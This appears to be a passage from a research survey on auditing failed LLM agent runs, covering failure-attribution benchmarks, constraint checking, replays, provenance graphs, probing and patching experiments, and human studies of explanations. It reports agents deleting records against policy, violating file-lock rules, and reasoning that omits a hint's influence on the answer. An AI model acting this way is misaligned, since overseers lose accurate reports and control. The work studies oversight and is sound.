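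These runs also revealed the failing step through the agent's written reasoning, which the injection procedure left in place up to the error and omitted afterwards. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9.

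On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the errors agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The difference in tasks may explain part of this contrast, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in general agent tasks were natural. Within the general agent tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank to 12.5 points, which could be due to chance. An auditor deals with natural failures, so a high score on planted ones is weak evidence that a trained method would help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers a more relevant test. It uses 885 failed runs in coding, computer use and science, all with natural errors, and people verified the first mistake in each.

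### What fuller records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of its runs. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and recorded the complete input to every model call, along with each system's configuration, design documents and code. They then removed parts of the record and measured how often GPT-4o, which could browse the record with simple tools, named the right component and step:

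| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

This experiment is the closest test of whether extra information about state helps a model diagnose failures. The complete record raised step accuracy by about three-quarters, but the model still missed the failing step in 70% of runs. GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

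However, the experiment does not compare input text with environment state. The benchmark counts tool calls and their results as outputs, so even the record with the least information included what the tools had returned. The inputs added each agent's context, meaning the instructions, messages and history it received. Some of the gain may also have come from telling the diagnostician what the agents were supposed to do, since the benchmark stores the original task in the inputs and the configuration data.

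The second row is more relevant to state. The inputs normally include the task, so the seven-point drop in step accuracy (about 15 runs) probably comes from losing the configuration and design. These contain facts that an agent may never read, such as which other agents exist and which tools they have. But they describe how the system was built and stay the same from run to run. In the deletion run, a complete record of this kind would contain the outdated page and the agent's instructions, but not the fact that the company had switched off the backup.

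Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. The diagnostician located 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan may have no noticeable effect until a later action fails, whereas late errors tend to leave visible contradictions.

### Checking constraints step by step

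AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, searches for contradictions systematically by checking each step of a run against constraints the run should satisfy. It derives general constraints from the tools' specifications and the company's policy, if there is one. At each step, it adds constraints based on the task and what has happened so far.

Each constraint $C$ has a guard, $G_C$, which determines whether the constraint applies at step $k$, and an assertion, $\Phi_C$, which the step must satisfy:

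$$\text{result}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } G_C(k) = 0 \\ \Phi_C(k) & \text{if } G_C(k) = 1 \end{cases}$$

In one retail run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint to check that number by counting the available options in the tool's response. Code can run this kind of check, while a language model evaluates constraints that require interpretation. AgentRx logs each violation with its step number and supporting evidence. A language model then reads the trace and the log, identifies the first unrecoverable error and assigns it to one of nine categories, such as a misread tool result or a system failure.

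Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5. The fairest measure of what the constraints contribute is the difference between the same model with and without the violation log:

| Failed runs | Correct step, trace only | Correct step, trace and violations |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents (42) | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks (44) | 32.6% | 34.1% |
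| Sample from earlier benchmarks (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log made a difference of about five runs in retail, four in the sample from earlier benchmarks and fewer than one in each of the other two sets. Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on prior work by an average of 75%, but the prior work in that comparison is an adapted Who&When prompt that scored only 18.8% on the retail runs. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a better basic prompt. The constraints may have added so little to the incident and web runs because those runs, unlike the retail ones, had no written policy.

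A real violation can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one web run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, but AgentRx focused on a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51. In a cloud incident, a database query failed because of a connection problem, but the log was full of checks on whether the agent had written the query correctly.

The method also depends on having correct rules. If the retailer's policy required a confirmed backup before any permanent deletion, the guard would apply to the delete call, and the assertion would check for a tool result confirming the backup. AgentRx would find none and flag the call. But if the outdated page were the only policy, a constraint based on it would require the agent to try archiving before deleting. The agent did try that first, so the log would show no violation.

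### Replaying with a corrected step

Identifying a step as the cause of a failure implies that a different action there would have changed the outcome. *DoVer* (2025) tests this by editing the run at the suspected step and replaying it from there. It measures progress toward the goal as well as final success, so a correction can get partial credit even if the agent makes another mistake later.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, the system restarts the agents and returns the recorded responses as long as each request matches the original. At the chosen step it inserts a correction, and from then on the model and tools respond live. The method still requires restoring any outside systems to their earlier state, with the practical limits already described for replays.

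Luan and colleagues tested single-step corrections on 536 failed runs of web tasks. Correcting one step with visible symptoms, such as repeated actions or an unresolved error, made 20.2% of the runs succeed, compared with 3.7% for a random step and 1.3% for the last step. Restarting from scratch succeeded within three attempts in 6.9% of cases. The symptoms were therefore useful, but the targeted corrections also included advice suited to the symptom, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much from the choice of step.

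A rescued run is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, so a few rescues may be luck. In one failed run, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but could not extract the data. In a complete rerun, they still could not extract the data, but gave the accepted answer, 30%, and said they had relied on general historical patterns.

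Replays added little to the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' diagnostician. It proposed up to three candidate steps, changed the input at each to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised its accuracy at identifying the failing step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues stopped each replay after three steps because many of the failures reflected flaws in the system's design, and a corrected agent could easily fail again.

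*CUA-Master* (2026), a method for improving agents that operate a computer, gives the diagnostician direct access to state. The diagnostician examines the live environment, the trace and the results of automatic checks, then estimates the earliest step at which the state diverged from what the task required. *CUA-Master* then restores a snapshot of the machine from before that step and tries again. Running the same diagnostician with and without access to the machine would measure how much state helps more directly than adding or removing the agents' inputs.

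### From the step to the facts behind it

Replaying a run with one step corrected can confirm that the step mattered, but it doesn't show what led the agent to take it. If the auditor forces the agent to stop instead of calling the delete tool, the records survive whether the page misled the agent, the agent reacted to the archive error, or it would have deleted them anyway. AgentRx's categories narrow the possibilities, but "misread tool result" does not identify which result or what was wrong with it.

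*TRACE* (2026) tries to trace a failure to its source in the agent's context. In one test case, an agent that pays suppliers uses an instruction file that covers invoices under $50,000, although the current policy lowers that limit to $25,000. Given an invoice for $45,000, the agent sends it through ordinary payment and ignores a field stating that it needs a procurement review. Diagnosing the failure by step would identify the ignored field. Tracing it to Section 4.2 of the instruction file is more useful, but an auditor can recognize that section as wrong only by comparing it with the policy.

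To find such sources, an auditor needs to know which data each action used, and a chronological log does not show this directly. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) developed *AgentTrails*, which converts the log into a *provenance graph*, a diagram of where each piece of data came from and where it went. Each node is either a tool call or a piece of data, such as a file, search result or returned value. An arrow runs from a call to the data it produced, and from the data to any later call that used it.

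The program first adds the links it can establish exactly. If $K(e_j)$ is the set of identifiers for a data item from call $j$, such as a filename or web address, and $\text{refs}(c_i)$ is the set of identifiers in the arguments of call $i$, it draws a link when

$$K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(c_i) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad j < i$$

The program then records weaker candidate links, such as when a term in an earlier result appears again in a later call. A language model can propose changes to the graph, which the program accepts only if they refer to existing nodes and respect the order of events. Exact links, candidate links and the model's additions remain distinguishable, so an auditor can see the basis for each.

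In a physics calculation, the graph showed which constants fed into an intermediate value and how two later calculations reused it, although the steps were scattered through the log. AgentTrails can also merge graphs from several runs. In a comparison of three gene-analysis runs, the lower-scoring ones contained extra tool calls away from the main path. These are demonstrations, and nobody has yet shown that the graphs help locate errors. Wu and colleagues have hand-labeled 234 correct links in ten traces but have not published the program's accuracy on them.

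Even an accurate link shows only that data could have influenced an action. In the deletion run, the graph would link the delete call exactly to the search that supplied its record numbers, but that search was not the reason for the deletion. The instruction page shares no identifier with the call, so its influence would appear at most as a weak candidate link based on words such as "delete" and "inactive". The permission would not appear in the graph because no tool call returned it.

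## Experiments on whether agents act on the true state

A record can show that an agent received a fact, but not that the agent acted on it. Suppose an auditor reports that an agent moved a file because the file was unlocked. The report is wrong if the agent would have moved the file anyway, or if the agent relied on an earlier lock status that happened to match the current one. Researchers test such explanations by changing what a model reads, its written reasoning, or the numbers inside it, and checking whether its action changes.

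### Moving files while the locks change

Mouseli and Moayedi built a file system in which locks change while an agent archives unlocked log files. The agent must also leave a separate report file locked at the end. The opening message lists every lock, and each run lasts at most eight turns and includes three lock changes. Attempts to move or delete a locked file fail, but they still count as violations of the rule against touching locked files.

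The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason before each command or give the command directly. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts were violations. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the model's earlier writing stayed in the context. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of runs with reasoning and 44% without, so the models did not reduce violations by avoiding the task.

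Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning written just before the command. Also keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. But in runs twice as long, it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

An agent's old notes can cause errors once the state changes. In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a notice that its lock had changed. Without reasoning, the model tried to move the newly locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the context, and in 10 when they were not. With both notes and reasoning, it did so in 21. In all 21, the same lock had also changed earlier in the run, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, labeling each notice with its place in the sequence reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

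### An accurate list of locks was not enough

If the agent's only problem were working out the locks, giving it the correct values should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 prompts per model from partway through runs and varied the text that came just before the command. The table shows how many of the resulting attempts were violations:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
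| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning written for a different run | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the accurate table, about a third of Qwen3-8B's attempts were still violations. Violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model checked locks much less often (18 times instead of 155) and tried to move more files. The row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to process but no useful content, didn't help.

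Unnoticed changes also explain few of the violations in the full runs. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the file's last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since, so the model had the correct value in its context but did not apply the rule to it. Outdated information about the locks could explain at most the other six. The state-tracking violations that a judge flagged in airline runs could likewise include both outdated information and failures to apply a rule to correct information.

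### Asking the model about the state

The simplest way to learn what a model takes to be true is to ask it. The experimenters score the model's answer to their question about a file's lock with the *state readout*:

$$s_f = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

The *AUROC* measures how often a readout scores a randomly chosen locked file above a randomly chosen unlocked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated value was still current and 0.28 when it was outdated. A score this far below chance means that the model tended to give the old value. After the model reasoned, its score on outdated values rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.85 on current values and 0.56 on outdated ones, and reasoning did not improve its score on outdated values.

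A model may also work out the state of a box only when asked about it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, described seven boxes to a model, then listed objects that someone added, removed or moved. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. From the activations at the end of a question about one box, the probes predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. But they identified which box held each object less than 30% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing.

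The researchers conclude that the model doesn't keep an updated record of the boxes as it reads, and gathers the relevant facts only once the question is clear. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a similar mechanism, in which the model marks people, objects and states by their order of appearance and uses those marks to look up the state when it gets a question. If agents work this way, a correct answer to an auditor's question doesn't show that the model had worked out the same fact when it acted.

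### Where the answer and the action come from

Mouseli and Moayedi tested this possibility with *activation patching*. They prepared two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They ran the model on the unlocked copy, but at one layer and one part of the prompt they replaced its activations with those from the locked copy. The measure is how much of the difference between the two copies this restores:

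$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

Here $x$ is either the state readout or the log-probability of the command to move the file. If $R$ is 0, replacing the activations did not change $x$, and if $R$ is 1, the replaced activations account for the full difference in $x$.

Activations over the run's history, excluding the word that stated the lock, restored up to 0.57 of the difference for Qwen3-8B's command. They restored at most 0.19 for its answer about the lock, while activations over the question restored up to 0.72. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. The answer therefore depended largely on what the model computed while reading the question, and the question was not in the prompt when the model chose a command.

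Even when the answer and the action agree, they may have different sources. In 53 pairs of prompts, Qwen3-8B's answer and command both followed an outdated value, but patching traced them mainly to different parts of the prompt. An auditor who asked this model about the lock would have received an answer consistent with its action, but would not have learned from it how the model chose that action. These tests used the models without written reasoning, so they provide little evidence about an agent that states its conclusion before acting.

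### Swapping the reasoning

To test whether an agent acts on its written reasoning, the experimenters again used pairs of prompts that differed in whether one file was locked. They had the model reason about each prompt, then swapped the reasoning between the two. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never tried to move the locked file in any of 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked file, it tried to move the locked file in 43 pairs and the unlocked file in 45, so the true state of the lock made almost no difference once the reasoning was fixed. With reasoning written for the unlocked file, Qwen3.5-9B tried to move the file in 41 of 104 pairs, whether the file was locked or unlocked.

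The models differed when the lock had changed once since the opening message, so that the agent had to work out its current value. The table shows how often each model tried to move the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
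| The model's own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the opposite state | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models followed the outdated value and moved the file more often when it was locked. Qwen3-8B's reasoning corrected this, and swapping the reasoning reversed its behavior. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning after a change made it stop moving locked files, but it seldom led the model to move unlocked ones either, so swapping the reasoning had little effect. Qwen3.5-9B did act on swapped reasoning when the lock had not changed, moving the locked file in 155 of 303 matching pairs.

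*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes a similar experiment with another open model, gpt-oss-20b, which moves through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the partial reasoning from another and had the model choose a move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid in the prompt. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice changed its preferred move every time when it was fairly undecided, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure.

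### Written reasoning as evidence

These experiments support using an agent's reasoning to explain its action, as long as the explanation refers to what the agent concluded. "The agent moved beta.log because it had concluded that the file was unlocked" can be true whether or not the file was unlocked. If the conclusion was wrong, the auditor has to find out why separately.

It is harder to say which sentence of the reasoning mattered. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed the explicit statements about a file's lock in the model's finished reasoning and left the rest unchanged. Across both models, there was only one pair in which this changed whether the agent moved the file. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The agent apparently followed the plan at the end of the reasoning. The statement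 about the lock may still have shaped that plan when the model first wrote it. A full test would have to change the statement and let the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning.

A sound plan also has to follow from the facts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An auditor who reads only the final decision and the action would miss this failure because the two match.

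A model's reasoning can also leave out a cause of its answer. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions 100 times each, with and without a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions, the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each one the researchers found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would miss the hint's effect, but rerunning the question without the hint would reveal it.

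The model may also settle on an action well before its reasoning states one. In the grid experiment, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Adding a sentence often changed even a confident choice, so the remaining text could still matter. But changes in the preferred move were seldom caused by a corrected view of the grid. Of 682 such changes, only 14 coincided with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about its current state.

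### Reading the state from activations

Probes can check what information a model holds without asking it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested general-purpose models on sequences produced by simple random processes with hidden states. Simple linear probes on the models' activations could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. A probe can therefore find information that is not written in the text.

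It is less clear that probes help with agents. On the file task, probes identified the locks with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 77% for a classifier that used only word frequencies in the visible text. The probes also did much worse on outdated values, where an auditor would most need them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from gpt-oss-20b's activations. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, which they take as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, the model's moves were right more often on the real grid (86.9%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%), which suggests that the map missed some of the information the model used. In an open grid,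 two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would also look right on a slightly inaccurate map by chance.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* turns the comparison between state and action into a number. If $\hat q(s)$ is the probability that the probes assign to state $s$, $g$ is the value the agent seems to place on a state, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the *belief–action gap* is

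$$R_{\text{gap}} = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

The gap is zero if the agent took the best action given its decoded state, and larger if it passed up a better one. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the probes became worse at locating the agent. Reasoning thus seems to have improved how the model used its information without making that information more precise. But the researchers had to infer $g$ from the agent's moves, and their estimate predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a better estimate of $g$.

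Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied a fact about the model itself, whether it needed a tool to answer a question. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, four models made the wrong choice about using a calculator in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often detect the need for a tool, and most of the wrong choices were mismatches between what the probes detected and what the model did. The probes were less reliable on factual questions, so it is harder to tell whether the model failed to register the need or failed to act on it.

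### Changing the decoded state

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it, so researchers edit the activations to test for use. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe on a retail customer-service agent to tell which earlier tool call had supplied information to a later one. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a guess based only on the calls' positions. When they replaced the activations at the earlier call with those from another run, the probe's later reading changed, but the agent made the same tool call.

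Several other edits failed similarly. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choice of move only by replacing activations in all layers at once. In the experiments on the belief–action gap, pushing the activations toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction.

But an edit can fail because it misses the part of the activations that the model uses. In Qwen3-8B, Mouseli and Moayedi found that one type of probe identified the lock almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99), yet patching along its direction restored at most 2% of the difference in the model's answer. A direction based on the average difference between locked and unlocked cases was slightly worse at identifying the lock, but patching along it restored most of the difference in the answer. This patch had almost no effect on the command, which again suggests that the answer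 and the action have separate sources.

The timing of an edit also affects whether it works. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them down. Swapping an intermediate result at the start of this process changed the answer to match in 90.1% of cases, but the same swap five steps later did so in only 0.5%. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that probe-based edits applied to all eight layers did steer the board state reflected in the predictions of small models trained on variants of the board game Othello. The failed edits on agents are therefore weak evidence that agents ignore the decoded information.

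### Larger models and richer environments

Models can follow a stated fact reliably when it leads directly to an action. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, had GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max choose among six actions. Given only the part of the record that determined the right action, both models were correct every time. When Jia replaced that part with the same part of another record, GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong record in 96% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53%. But that part contained the code of the action to take, so the models only had to copy it. In the file task, by contrast, the table of locks listed facts, and the model had to apply the rule itself.

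Model size may also change the results. Reasoning reduced violations in every Qwen3 model that Mouseli and Moayedi tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reduction was smaller at 14 billion (11.5 points) than at 8 billion (20.5 points) because larger models made fewer errors without reasoning. The much larger models that companies deploy might make few such errors on a task this simple. They also usually reason before acting, so the swap tests are more relevant to them than the results without reasoning. Those tests covered two models from one developer, and an auditor could repeat them on another model only if its provider let outsiders supply the reasoning.

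The file task is also easier than real work because the full history, which determines every lock, stays in the context. In the deletion run, the context didn't show that the company had switched off the backup, so the agent could have reasoned perfectly about the text and still reached the wrong conclusion. Even if the agent had mentioned the backup in its reasoning, an auditor could have tested that explanation only by correcting the page's sentence about the backup and letting the agent reason again.

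## Human experiments comparing highlighting with descriptions of state

An accurate explanation of an agent can still be useless to its reader. To measure whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, such as predicting a model's output or picking out a faulty agent, and compare their results with and without the explanation. Most of the experiments relevant to highlighting and state descriptions used text classifiers or game-playing agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an auditor of a language agent would do.

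### Highlighted words

Highlighting can help readers remember text, but it can also increase their trust in a model without good reason. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) cites a 1974 experiment in which students recalled highlighted passages better than the rest of a document. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

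A stricter test is whether people can predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students on two models. One classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs, then repeated the process with explanations added to the examples. In the other, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. This resembles an auditor asking what an agent would have done if something had been different. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not score well just by giving the right answers.

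Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed this, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error:

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the five most influential words or fields | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly always leads to the same output | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
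| Prototype: a similar example, with the features that mattered | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary: a series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on income records made a clear difference. Its p-value was 0.014, so a change at least this large would arise about 1.4% of the time if the explanation had no effect. The experiment is too small to show that people reason better about lists of named facts, such as income records or state variables, than about words. A gap as large as the one between LIME's two results would arise by chance about one time in eight. With ten results, at least one as strong as LIME's on income records would turn up about 13% of the time even if no explanation helped.

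One test item shows how word scores can mislead. A review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. LIME listed all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. A student who relied on these weights would have expected the output to stay the same. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

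Some older evidence suggests that word explanations help people recognize a faulty text model. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an experiment with two classifiers, where the one with the better test score would have done worse on new material. The experimenters concluded that explanations helped people decide which one to trust. But highlighting suits this kind of fault, because a word unrelated to the topic stands out once it is shaded. In the deletion run, by contrast, the shading would fall on an instruction that looks sensible.

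*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 166 people compared highlighted words with written explanations of why a classifier had judged a product review fake or genuine. A language model wrote the explanations, using prompts based on interviews with ten people about how they judge reviews. Participants rated the two formats on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The averages all favoured the written explanations, ranging from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. One participant wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

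The experiment did not test whether the written explanations helped anyone judge the classifier, so these ratings do not show that they did. Participants' ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so the scales mostly measured general approval. The written explanations also used cues that people already considered important, which could make the explanations convincing even where the classifier had relied on something else. They described the review's text, so preferring them is not the same as preferring an explanation based on state.

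### Naming the missing condition

The closest comparison between highlighting and stating a fact about the environment comes from *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020). It used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player must turn on a switch before pushing the box. If a participant tried an impossible move, the game showed an explanation and restarted.

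One group learned which condition was missing. The other saw a saliency map of the screen and read that an AI agent in the same position would focus on the highlighted parts. The highlighted area always included the switch.

| | Missing condition named (23 people) | Saliency map (25 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 43.8 seconds | 134.2 seconds | 0.021 |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 | 52.6 | 0.038 |

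The saliency group took three times as long but needed only about 50% more steps, so they spent more time on each step. They may have been working out what the highlighting meant. Their times varied much more than the other group's, so a few very slow players could account for much of the gap. Every participant received one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the saliency map helped a little, had no effect or hindered players.

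Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses but discarded 12 from participants who did not report looking at the explanation. If people ignored one type of explanation more often than the other, the remaining groups may have differed in patience or attention, which could have distorted the comparison.

A more serious limitation for auditors is that participants had to solve the game, not work out why an agent had failed. The message about the switch gave them a rule they needed, while the saliency map showed them where an agent would look. In the deletion run, a comparable message would be that the database refused a command because the account had no delete permission. That would help an employee who wanted to delete records, but it would not explain why an agent had tried to.

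The experiment is still relevant because the program found the missing condition by testing the environment. It starts with a set $H$ of facts that were false when the move failed. It then samples other game states and, each time the move works in a state $s$, keeps only the facts that are true there:

$$H \leftarrow H \cap C(s)$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of facts that are true in state $s$. Suppose the database refuses a deletion at a time when the account has no delete permission and the backup is off. Both the permission and the backup are then possible conditions. If another deletion succeeds while the backup is off, the program can rule out the backup.

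If no facts remain in $H$, the list must have left out the condition that mattered. Knowing this would be useful to an auditor, whose own list of state variables may be incomplete. The game's list came from six graduate students, who had played the game and then described what seemed relevant. To use the same method on a company's systems, the auditor would need a test copy to try the action under many conditions.

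### What the agent expected to gain

An auditor might also ask what the agent expected its action to achieve. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied this with 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four map areas each turn. At 14 points, they predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, bars showing expected reward, both or neither.

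The bars divided the agent's total expected reward into parts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$, and each $Q_c$ is the part from one source, such as damaging an enemy fort. A viewer could compare the bars for two actions to see what the agent expected to gain or lose by choosing one over the other.

The saliency maps were closer to state-level attribution than their name suggests. The program changed one property of an object in the agent's input, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, rather than blurring patches of the screen. It then measured how much the expected rewards changed. Each property had its own map, so viewers could see which property of which object mattered. The experiment cannot show whether highlighting or state information is better, because its highlighting already contained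 information about state.

At the end of the experiment, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all participants, those who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar effect from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

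The reward bars also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behavior. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it had learned to predict penalties for this. After training, it attacked its own side only when it had no other option, but it still predicted these penalties, even when it attacked enemies. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Taken alone, this result is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anderson and colleagues picked it out from 18 themes in the descriptions. Most people who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

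The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next target. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from all the maps and bars. But sometimes people needed more than one explanation. At one decision point where the agent's own health was a key factor, everyone who saw only reward bars made the wrong prediction.

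*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with written explanations of which objects influenced the reward an agent expected. In it, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down around obstacles in a small grid, without knowing which objects were dangerous. After each move, one group read, for example, that the lower route passed near dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. A second group saw a heat map of the reward the agent expected from each square. A third saw the average expected reward for each route, and a fourth learned only which way the agent had gone.

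| Explanation | People who got both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Dangerous objects or rewards named | 85.7% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63.2% |
| Average expected reward for each route | 66.7% |
| None | 55.0% |

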